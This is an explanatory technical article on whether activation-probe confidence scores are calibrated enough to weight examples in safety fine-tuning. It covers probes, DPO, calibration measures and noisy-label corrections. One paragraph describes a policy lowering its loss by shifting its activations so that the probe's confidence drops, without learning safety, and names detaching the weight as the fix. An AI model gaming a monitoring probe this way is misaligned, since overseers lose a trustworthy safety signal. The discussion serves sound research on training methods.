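# How trustworthy are probe confidence scores as weights in safety fine-tuning?

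## What does it mean to weight safety training by a probe's confidence?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model, after it has learned to predict text, on examples meant to make its responses less harmful or more honest. Labels mark a response as safe or unsafe, or as better than another response, and some of these labels are wrong. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites a figure of only about 63% for agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. A developer who suspects that some labels are worse than others can give the doubtful ones less weight, but needs a number for how doubtful each label is. A probe can provide one with little compute. It is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations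 as input and gives a probability, for example that a response is harmful. Weighting by probe confidence means turning that probability into a number that multiplies the example's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) uses an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. The activations contain much of what the model has computed about the text. People can't read this information directly from the numbers, but a simple classifier can often extract it.

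The simplest is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for image-recognition networks. Call the activations h. For a yes-or-no property such as harmfulness, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The total, called the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. The result p is the confidence score.

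To fit the probe, a researcher collects responses, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs the language model over them and stores the activations. Standard software then finds the w and b that minimize the average cross-entropy, where each harmful response contributes −log p and each harmless one contributes −log(1 − p). The language model does not change. Galatolo and Beloucif needed under a minute on a single graphics processor to extract activations for up to 500 labelled pairs and fit a probe to them.

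A response has many tokens but needs a single weight, so someone must also decide how to combine the token scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic linear probe that averages w·h over all tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. Other versions use only the last token or the highest-scoring one. The paper's probes flag prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has put misuse probes informed by this work into the public versions of its Gemini models.

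Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and made sure that taking a reading never influenced the network. Weighting training examples by a probe's score removes that separation, because the score determines how strongly each example changes the model the probe is measuring.

### Training on single responses and on pairs

In supervised safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, such as a dangerous request paired with a refusal. The loss for each example is −log of the probability the model assigns to the response. The model being trained is called the policy, π, which is a distribution over responses to a prompt.

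Preference training uses pairs instead. Two responses answer the same prompt, and an annotator marks one as preferred. To get from such marks to a loss one needs some theory of where they come from, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)

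Only the difference counts. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the policy to earn high reward. It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the responses varied. A probe is also fit on one kind of text, so it too may become inaccurate if the policy strays too far from that text.

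Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form: it gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solve this for r, and the reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

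margin m = β·[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

loss = −log sigmoid(m)

The margin is zero at the start, when policy and reference are identical, and grows as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

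The source of the responses also matters. On-policy data come from the current policy; off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as another model or an earlier version of this one. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses before training begins, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as training continues. Many developers instead reuse public datasets. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed weighted preference optimization to address the mismatch between the data and the current policy. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) summarises it, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. These weights don't depend on whether the label is right, which is what a probe's confidence is supposed to track.

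### From a score to an update

With weights, the total loss over a dataset is

L = w₁·loss₁ + w₂·loss₂ + … = Σ wᵢ·lossᵢ

where wᵢ is the confidence weight of example i (a single number, unrelated to the list w inside the probe). Here is how one pair might go through, with invented figures. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked wireless network. One response declines and suggests asking for guest access, the other gives working steps, and an annotator has marked the first as preferred. The language model processes both, and the probe turns the activations into logits of −2 for the refusal and 1.5 for the instructions. The harmfulness scores are therefore 0.12 and 0.82. A simple rule is to use the gap as the weight, 0.70, and to use zero whenever the gap points against the annotator's label. Many other rules are possible.

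The gradient of the DPO loss pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, in proportion to sigmoid(−m). At the start of training m is 0, so this factor is 0.5, and the wireless pair's weight of 0.70 reduces it to 0.35. A pair of borderline responses with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 has a weight of only 0.10, which reduces the factor to 0.05. Other things equal, the wireless pair moves the policy seven times as much as the borderline pair.

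DPO already weights each pair by sigmoid(−m), where m is the pair's margin. Once the margin reaches 2, this weight has dropped to 0.12 and the pair has little further effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the policy can degenerate. If a pair is mislabeled and the policy favors the response that really is better, the margin on the recorded label is negative. At a margin of −2, the weight rises to 0.88. DPO's weight is therefore largest where the policy and the label disagree, whether the mistake is the policy's or the annotator's. A low probe weight would help when the annotator is wrong, but a probe that is confidently wrong about the same pair would leave DPO's weight nearly unchanged.

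The scores can come from a frozen copy of the model made before training, or from the policy itself at every step. In the second case the weight w depends on the parameters being trained, so the gradient of w·loss is w times the gradient of the loss plus the loss times the gradient of w. Because of the second term, training can lower the total loss by shifting the policy's activations until the probe's confidence drops, without teaching the policy anything about safety. The standard remedy is to detach the weight, or treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Weighted preference optimization does this with its weights. Detaching removes the second term, but the activations can still change for other reasons.

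### Four uses of a score

Developers can use a probe's confidence score for more than weighting safety training, and much of the available evidence comes from studies of those other uses.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses confidence as a training weight, but the confidence comes from a small language model trained as an annotator, not from a probe.

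A soft label uses the probe's score as the training target. Brown and Russell fit probes on a large model's activations for multiple-choice questions, then trained a small model to match the probe's probabilities over the answers. On algebra problems, the probe was correct 52% of the time and the large model's own output 45%, so the probe provided better targets. In a preference loss with margin m, a soft label that gives probability q to the recorded order turns the loss into −q·log sigmoid(m) − (1 − q)·log sigmoid(−m). With q = 0.8, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4, and beyond that point the pair pulls the policy back. A weight of 0.8 only weakens the push toward a larger margin, without setting a point where it stops. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) combines aspects of both by multiplying the margin by 2q − 1 inside the loss, so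 a pair with an even split contributes no gradient.

A threshold turns the score into a decision, such as which response to call preferred or which cases to send to a more careful judge. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave low-cost labellers a lie detector that works on model internals. The score can also be a reward or penalty in the policy's training objective. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes this way to grade a model's corrections of its own hallucinated claims. A reward changes which responses the policy moves towards, whereas a weight changes how much it learns from a response somebody has already labelled.

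| Use | What the score does | Example | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Multiplies the example's loss | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | Small annotator model, not a probe |
| Soft label | Splits the target between answers | Brown and Russell | Probe on a larger model, reasoning questions |
| Threshold | Decides a label or routes a case | Cundy and Gleave | Lie detector on model internals |
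| Reward or penalty | Becomes part of the training goal | Prasad and colleagues | Probes for hallucinated claims |

These uses require different properties of the score. Galatolo and Beloucif score both responses in a pair and label the higher-scoring one as preferred, so doubling every logit would not change any labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also rely on the order of scores in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They send the probe's uncertain cases to a larger model, choosing those nearest the median score rather than 0.5 because they found their probe imperfectly calibrated. A probe is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the cases it scores 0.9 should be positive. Thresholds mostly don't require calibration, provided someone sets the cut-off on suitable data.

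Weights need to be in the right proportion to one another, which a correct ranking doesn't guarantee. Doubling the logits raises the weight of the wireless example from 0.70 to 0.93 and that of the borderline pair from 0.10 to 0.20. The first pair then counts less than five times as much as the second, down from seven times, even though no response has changed rank. Multiplying every weight by the same constant would do little harm, since a smaller learning rate could undo it.

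Common choices in fitting a probe can distort its confidence scores as estimates of probability. The linear probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses "balanced" class weights, a common setting that makes the rare class count as much in total as the frequent one. If 5% of the responses are harmful, balancing multiplies the odds of harm by 19, so a response with a real chance of 1 in 20 gets a score of 0.5. This barely affects the ranking of responses or the usual headline measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe that helps choose training data for software tool calls reaches an AUROC of 0.986. That is excellent for choosing data, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

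The central question is whether a probe's scores are right in size as well as in order on the responses the policy is training on, and whether they stay right as training changes the policy. Few studies test this directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists the ways earlier work had used probe scores in training: as a loss term, as a reward or penalty, and as a label for preference data, but not as per-example weights. The closest test of such weights is *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018), which used image and factory data. It weighted examples by linear-probe confidence when training small classifiers, and accuracy rose by three to four percentage points on a standard image benchmark. However, it took the labels as given and used the probes to find examples too hard for a small model,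 which is a different reason for weighting. In safety fine-tuning, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) weights the loss by a safety probability, but that probability comes from a separate guardrail model whose input is the text, not the policy's activations.

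## Are probe scores calibrated before fine-tuning starts?

Probe scores often aren't calibrated before fine-tuning starts. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the average gap between a probe's raw scores and the observed frequencies ran from about 2 to 40 percentage points, depending on how the researchers fit the probe and what text they tested it on.

Write X for a response, s(X) for its score, and Y for its label, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probe is calibrated if

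P(Y = 1 | s(X) = s) = s

for every score s it gives. The probability on the left refers to a particular population of responses and a particular source of labels. A probe can therefore be calibrated on exam questions but not on chat messages, or against one judge but not against another.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows the error at each level of confidence. To draw one, researchers sort responses into bins by score, then plot the share of positives in each bin against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Points above it mean the scores are too low, and points below it mean they are too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) includes a reliability diagram for a language model that forecasts news events. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time, so that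 point lies well below the diagonal. A probe on the same model's activations stayed close to the diagonal at all confidence levels.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin counted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share of positives in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a probe scores 100 responses as follows (the figures are invented):

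| Bin | Responses | Mean score | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| High | 30 | 0.95 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.12. This understates the problem when the scores are used as weights, because the 30 responses in the high bin then carry 70% of the total weight, and their scores are off by 0.25. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) prefer the Kuiper statistic, which accumulates the gaps over the sorted scores. They weight each gap by its score because people act on the confident cases.

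ECE also changes with the choice of bins, so *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of predictions. On small samples, ECE is too high. For example, a perfectly calibrated probe tested on 100 responses spread evenly over ten bins will have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance alone.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful, either. In the example, 34 of the 100 responses are harmful, so a rule that scores every response 0.34 has an ECE of zero, but it would give every example the same weight. The Brier score, which is the mean of (s − y)², exposes this. It splits into two parts:

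Brier = mean of (s − f(s))² + mean of f(s)·(1 − f(s))

where f(s) is the observed share of positives among responses with score s. The first part is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the scores separate harmful from harmless responses. If every response in a bin has the bin's mean score, the probe in the table gets 0.022 + 0.156 = 0.178. The constant rule gets 0 + 0.224, which is worse.

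AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores preserves their order, so AUROC stays the same, but calibration can change a great deal. If someone triples a calibrated probe's logits, responses that scored 0.7 now score 0.93, and those that scored 0.3 now score 0.07, although 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are still harmful.

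### Why probes are off even on familiar data

Much of the miscalibration comes from the large number of activations per example. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The main training set had 800 examples, each with between 2,304 and 4,096 activations, depending on the model. With more activations than examples, the equations w·h + b = 1 for the correct answers and w·h + b = −1 for the wrong ones almost always have an exact solution. A linear probe can then separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random.

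Once the probe's weights w and bias b separate the two groups of training examples, multiplying both by any number above 1 moves every training score closer to its label and lowers the cross-entropy. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w and b, and the training scores approach 0 and 1 as training continues. The probe still misclassifies some new examples, with the same extreme scores.

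Regularization stops the growth by adding a penalty on the squared length of w. The size of the logits then depends on the penalty strength the researcher chose, and very little on observed frequencies. If the penalty is too weak, the scores stay near 0 and 1, and if it is too strong, they all move towards the middle. The same penalty also restrains the probe less when activations have large entries, because a small w is then enough to produce a large logit. Mishra and colleagues used a standard penalty, and in some test conditions nearly all the scores were still at one end of the scale.

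Clean training data make calibration worse. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements about classes of animals. Scores of 0 and 1 are correct on such statements, but they don't show how quickly confidence should fall on harder text. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately removed the hard cases from their data. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and they dropped examples rated from 4 to 7, along with any whose rating GPT-4o was unsure of. They filtered their evaluation data in the same way, so their calibration results don't cover borderline cases, where an intermediate weight would be most useful.

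Sampling equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses inflates the scores in the same way as the balanced class weights described earlier. If 1% of responses are harmful in practice, the odds are 99 times too high. If the real share is known, subtracting log 99, or 4.6, from every logit corrects this, but only while the share stays the same, and it may change during training.

Calibration also depends on how token logits are combined into one score for the response. For example, if a 200-token response contains ten tokens of dangerous instructions with logits of 4 and the rest have logits of −2, the mean logit is −1.7 and the score is 0.15. Cutting the harmless text to 30 tokens raises the score to 0.38, although the instructions are the same. Using the highest token logit instead of the mean gives 0.98 in both cases, but a long harmless response has more chances to contain one stray high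 token. Fitting the probe on the pooled value corrects the average error, but scores for long and short responses can still be off in opposite directions. Sarfati and colleagues compared ways of pooling on their forecasting model. Attention probes, which learn how much each token should count, ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that pool the covariances between activations ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

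### Platt and temperature scaling

Most of these errors stretch or shift the logits, and a small correction can undo that. Platt scaling passes the probe's logit z through a second logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(a·z + c)

The researcher fits a and c by minimizing cross-entropy on labelled responses that the probe wasn't trained on. For the tripled logits above, a would come out near 1/3. For the balanced training set, c would come out near −4.6. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) applies it to detectors of prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a model's input:

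p = sigmoid(z / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. A logit of zero gives 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct the shift caused by training on a balanced set. Neither method changes AUROC if a is positive. Both apply the same curve to all responses, so neither helps if the scores are too high for one kind of text and too low for another.

Mishra and colleagues tested Platt scaling on four models and four writing styles. It cut the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, only lowered it to 0.234, probably because it overfit the 100 or so examples available. For questions in textbook style, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.231 to 0.086. With about 100 test examples, much of the remaining error could be due to chance.

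Some work on monitoring uses "calibration" to mean setting alarm thresholds. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, chooses its probes' thresholds on harmless traffic and works with raw logits throughout. Setting thresholds this way controls false alarms but doesn't turn the scores into probabilities, so it makes them no better suited to serve as weights.

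### What researchers have measured

The fullest results for a safety probe come from McKenzie and colleagues. Their probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and score whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and drew reliability diagrams on six other datasets for each of the three best designs.

The probes are notably badly calibrated on two datasets, MTS Dialog and Mental Health. MTS Dialog, a set of medical conversations, has only 86 test examples, or fewer than nine per bin if there are ten bins, and the researchers attributed the poor result to the small sample. Mental Health has 540 examples, so sample size is a weaker explanation there. The probes also ranked the Mental Health examples poorly, and the researchers concluded that the probes had failed to learn what high stakes means in that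 dataset. The researchers did not single out HH-RLHF (2,984 examples), Aya Redteaming (1,513), ToolACE (734) or MT Samples (604). Across the datasets, the calibration curves lie mostly above the diagonal, so the scores are generally too low relative to GPT-4o's labels.

When probe scores are used as weights, differences in calibration between datasets matter more than a shortfall they all share. A fine-tuning set usually mixes several sources, so two examples equally likely to be harmful would get different weights because one came from a medical dialogue and the other from a red-teaming exercise.

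The diagrams in *Features as Rewards* look better than those from McKenzie and colleagues. The study fit four probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT: two that find and classify hallucinated claims and two that grade the model's retractions and corrections of them. It describes all four as well calibrated, based on plots, but gives no ECE. It also cites McKenzie and colleagues as evidence that probes are well calibrated, which is a stronger claim than their diagrams support. *Features as Rewards* tested its probes on held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, with responses from the same model and labels from the same grader. McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic text and tested on datasets from elsewhere, which is more like safety fine-tuning on a mixture of public data.

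To offset class imbalance, *Features as Rewards* counted successful corrections double when fitting one probe and successful retractions half when fitting another. If the probes fit their weighted data well, a correction with an even chance of success should score 0.67 and a retraction with an even chance should score 0.33. This seems at odds with the paper's plots, but they don't come with numbers that would show whether it happened.

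Studies of truthfulness and correctness do give numbers:

| Study | What the probe predicts | ECE on data like the training set | ECE on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether a medical answer is correct | 0.19–0.27 | 0.26–0.40 (same questions in other writing styles) |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Whether a forecast will prove correct | 0.04–0.10 | 0.06 (sports news), 0.14 (Al Jazeera news) |
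| Radharapu and colleagues | Whether a model's verdict on a pair is correct | 0.02–0.09 | 0.05–0.19 (two other benchmarks) |

These are raw scores, with no Platt or temperature scaling. The last row covers six models of standard design; one of the two mixture-of-experts models did worse. The amount of training data probably explains part of the spread. Mishra and colleagues had far fewer examples than activations, while Sarfati and colleagues trained two of their probes on 11,835 forecasts each. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on about 23,000 judged pairs to minimize the Brier score directly. The tasks differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

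Changing the writing style affected the scale of the scores more than their order. In the medical study, AUROC was about 0.10 lower on average for other styles than for textbook prose. But for one model, the best cut-off between correct and incorrect answers was 0.64 for questions in textbook style, 0.97 for those in a patient's words, and 0.04 for colloquial ones.

### Calibrated to whom?

The labels in both safety studies came from other language models, GPT-4o in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other. A reliability diagram based on these labels therefore shows how well the probe predicts the labeling model's judgments. When McKenzie and colleagues find scores that are too low relative to GPT-4o's labels, the probe may be underrating the stakes or GPT-4o may be overrating them. They acknowledge that their probes may reproduce GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", though they checked samples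 by hand and found substantial agreement.

A probe score that is perfectly calibrated to a judge's labels can still overstate the chance of harm, even if the judge is fairly good. Suppose that 80% of the responses the judge calls harmful really are harmful, as are 5% of those it calls harmless, and that these rates are the same at every score. A score of 0.9 then means a real chance of harm of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.73, and no score can mean a chance above 0.80. Platt scaling on more of the judge's labels won't fix this. If the same judge also labelled the fine-tuning data, the weights will be high wherever its labels are predictable, including where they are predictably wrong.

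### From single responses to pairs

DPO needs the probability that one response is better than another, and two calibrated scores don't determine it without a further assumption, such as independence. Suppose response A has a 0.2 chance of being harmful and response B a 0.6 chance, both calibrated. If the two are independent, the probability that only A is harmless is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the probability that only B is harmless is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Given that exactly one is harmful, the probability that A is the harmless one is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. This equals the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, the same form as the Bradley-Terry model.

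But both responses answer the same prompt, so it is doubtful that whether one is harmful is independent of whether the other is. If A is harmful only when B is, then when exactly one response is harmful, the chance that it is B is 100%. If they are never harmful together, that chance is 75% in this example. The individual scores are equally well calibrated in both cases and under independence. And if both responses are harmful, a harmfulness probe may not show which is worse, though an annotator would still have to choose.

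In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the probe gave the wrong answer to a question about p-values a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still in the wrong order. Under the gap rule from the wireless example, the pair would get a weight of zero if it were labeled correctly. If the annotator had made the same mistake as the probe, the wrong label would get a weight of 0.997 before scaling and 0.55 after.

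A more direct method is to fit and calibrate the probe on pairs of responses. Radharapu and colleagues had language models compare two responses and give a verdict, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict was right. On pairs with human preference labels, the ECE was between 0.04 and 0.09 for the six standard models. The probes' confidence was too low on RewardBench, an easier benchmark where more of the verdicts were right. The researchers mention giving uncertain judgements less weight in training as a possible use, but they didn't test it. This method would also take more compute than an ordinary harmfulness probe, because a model has to read both responses and reason to a verdict before the probe can score it.

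## How should an uncertain label enter the loss?

Even with a perfectly calibrated probe, a developer has to choose how its probabilities enter the loss. If a preference pair's recorded label has a 90% chance of being right, a confidence weight or a soft label weakens the pair's push on the margin, whereas loss correction pushes the margin up harder than ordinary DPO does. All three can be justified by the theory of noisy labels, but under different assumptions about how labels go wrong.

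### Random flips at a known rate

Most of this theory predates preference training and concerns ordinary classifiers. In the simplest model, every example has a true label, which is flipped with a fixed probability e, the flip rate. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) looked for a loss that corrects for these flips on average.

Write L(+) for the loss of a prediction if the label is positive and L(−) for the loss of the same prediction if the label is negative. The corrected losses C(+) and C(−) must satisfy

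(1 − e)·C(+) + e·C(−) = L(+)

(1 − e)·C(−) + e·C(+) = L(−)

The first equation covers examples that are truly positive. A share 1 − e of them carry the right label and contribute C(+), the rest contribute C(−), and the average has to equal the loss on the true label. The second equation does the same for negatives. The solution is

C(+) = [(1 − e)·L(+) − e·L(−)] / (1 − 2e)

and C(−) is the same with the signs swapped. Natarajan and colleagues solved the more general problem in which positives and negatives have different flip rates.

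With e = 0.1, C(+) is 1.125·L(+) − 0.125·L(−). Suppose a classifier gives a truly positive example a 0.8 probability of being positive. Its cross-entropy is 0.22 on the true label and 1.61 on the wrong one, and the corrected losses are 0.05 and 1.78. The label is right with probability 0.9, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as the cross-entropy on the true label. The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on the true label.

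The correction makes the loss more random. The gap between the two possible losses has grown from 1.39 to 1.73, a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and at a flip rate of 0.4 the factor would be 5. For preference training with a simplified class of policies, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a bound on the number of pairs needed that grows by 1/(1 − 2e)², or about 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can also be negative even when the original loss is always positive. If the classifier above gave the positive label a probability of 0.95, C(+) would be −0.32.

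Some tasks need no correction at all. If both labels have the same flip rate, then

P(recorded positive) = (1 − 2e)·P(truly positive) + e

which is above one half exactly when the true probability is. A classifier that only has to pick the likelier label can therefore ignore the flips, given enough data. One of the best results in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, over 88% accuracy on a standard test problem with 40% of labels reversed, came from an ordinary support vector machine with no correction.

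Flipped labels affect DPO more, because it learns how strongly to prefer a response as well as which one to prefer. If people would prefer response A 95% of the time and 20% of labels flip, A wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons. The margin that fits the data best drops from 2.9 to 1.2, so the policy still prefers A, but much less strongly than it should.

### Changing the weights, the predictions or the loss

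A developer can also leave each loss value alone and change how much it counts. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, give an example x with recorded label y the weight

P(true label is y | x) / P(recorded label is y | x)

If both classes have the same flip rate e, and P is the denominator, this ratio equals (P − e) / [(1 − 2e)·P]. Suppose an example has a 90% chance of being truly positive and e is 0.1. Its recorded label is then positive 82% of the time. A positive label gets a weight of 0.9/0.82 = 1.10, and a negative one gets 0.1/0.18 = 0.56. Multiplying the 82% and 18% shares by these weights gives 0.90 and 0.10, the same shares as with clean labels. The weights can't be negative, so the loss keeps its lower bound.

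By Bayes' rule, the probability p that the recorded label is right equals (1 − e) times this weight, which gives 0.99 for the positive label and 0.50 for the negative one. If the flip rate e is the same for all examples, Liu and Tao's method therefore amounts to weighting by p. Weighting by 2p − 1 would instead give the negative label no weight, and the classifier would move towards complete certainty that the example is positive, when the correct probability is 90%.

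To compute the weights, Liu and Tao need the flip rates and, for each example, the probability of its recorded label. They tried to estimate that probability with a classifier such as logistic regression, the usual form of a probe, but it performed poorly. One alternative they propose, kernel density estimation, compares each example with its neighbours and works well when examples have few dimensions, but a language model's activations have thousands.

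*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) extended the correction to many classes using a transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets label j. Backward correction multiplies the losses for each possible label by the inverse of T. For two classes with equal flip rates, this is the formula for C(+) above. Forward correction multiplies the classifier's predicted probabilities by T, which turns a prediction of the true label into a prediction of the recorded one, and then applies the ordinary loss. The average loss then differs from the average loss on clean labels, but Patrini and colleagues proved that the same classifier minimizes both.

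In one test, they changed labels in selected classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, such as by marking 60% of trucks as automobiles. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% with clean labels. With the true matrix, backward correction reached 75.2% and forward correction reached 84.5%. With an estimated matrix, backward correction reached 66.7% and forward correction reached 74.8%.

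Backward correction can do harm even when the matrix is exactly right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 53.8% at a flip rate of 20%, compared with 63.5% without correction and 68.1% with forward correction. These are single runs, but the gaps are large. Patrini and colleagues suspect the cause is numerical trouble from inverting the matrix, or the drastic change the correction makes to the shape of the loss.

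The gains were much smaller on real labeling mistakes. On a million clothing images with noisy labels, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. A network trained on 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2%.

A suitable loss function can remove the need to know the flip rate. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant K for every prediction. With two labels and a flip rate e, the average loss on noisy labels is

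(1 − e)·L + e·(K − L) = (1 − 2e)·L + e·K

where L is the loss on the true label. As long as e is below one half, whatever minimizes L also minimizes this. The logistic loss in DPO isn't symmetric, since its two values add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and to 3.10 at a margin of 3. The sigmoid loss, sigmoid(−m), is symmetric, but its slope is nearly flat at large negative margins, so it hardly corrects a policy that is badly wrong. When Patrini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, accuracy was 76.0%, about 12 points lower than with cross-entropy.

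| Method | What it changes | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss (Natarajan and colleagues), the same as backward correction | Loss values | Flip rates |
| Importance reweighting (Liu and Tao) | Weight of each example | Flip rates, and the probability of each recorded label |
| Forward correction (Patrini and colleagues) | Predicted probabilities | Flip rates |
| Symmetric loss (Ghosh and colleagues) | The loss function | Only that the flip rate is below one half, if it is the same for all examples |

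*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates the bottleneck in using such methods, and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. Patrini and colleagues instead estimate the rates. They train a network on the noisy labels, find the example that most clearly belongs to each class, and use the network's predicted label probabilities for that example as the estimate. In preference data, these examples would be pairs where one response is clearly safer. Annotators probably make fewer mistakes on those pairs than on difficult ones, so the estimated error rates would be too low for the rest of the data.

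### When some labels are more doubtful than others

A probe is only useful for weighting if label quality differs between examples, so a single flip rate leaves out the case that matters most. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rate f(x) be any function of the example that stays below one half. For symmetric losses, they proved that the clean loss equals the noisy loss with each example weighted by

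1 / (1 − 2f(x))

plus a constant. This gives noisier examples *more* weight, the opposite of confidence weighting.

Wrong labels cancel right ones. Suppose two groups each contain 100 similar pairs, with 10% of labels wrong in the first group and 40% in the second. In the first, 90 labels push the policy the right way and 10 push it back, for a net push of 80. In the second, the net push is only 20. With clean labels, both groups would push equally hard, and weights of 1.25 and 5 restore that balance. The confidence weight 2p − 1, with p = 0.9 and p = 0.6, instead gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the net pushes become 64 and 4. Unweighted training already favours the cleaner group by 4 to 1, and confidence weighting raises this to 16 to 1.

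Relying on the cleaner group makes sense if the policy would learn the same thing from both, because the cleaner group has more signal per pair for about the same randomness. A weight of 5 would also multiply the randomness in the noisy group by 5. But annotators may agree about requests for bomb-making instructions and disagree about questions on medication doses. Confidence weights would then train the policy mostly on the bomb-making requests, and it could remain unreliable on the dosing questions.

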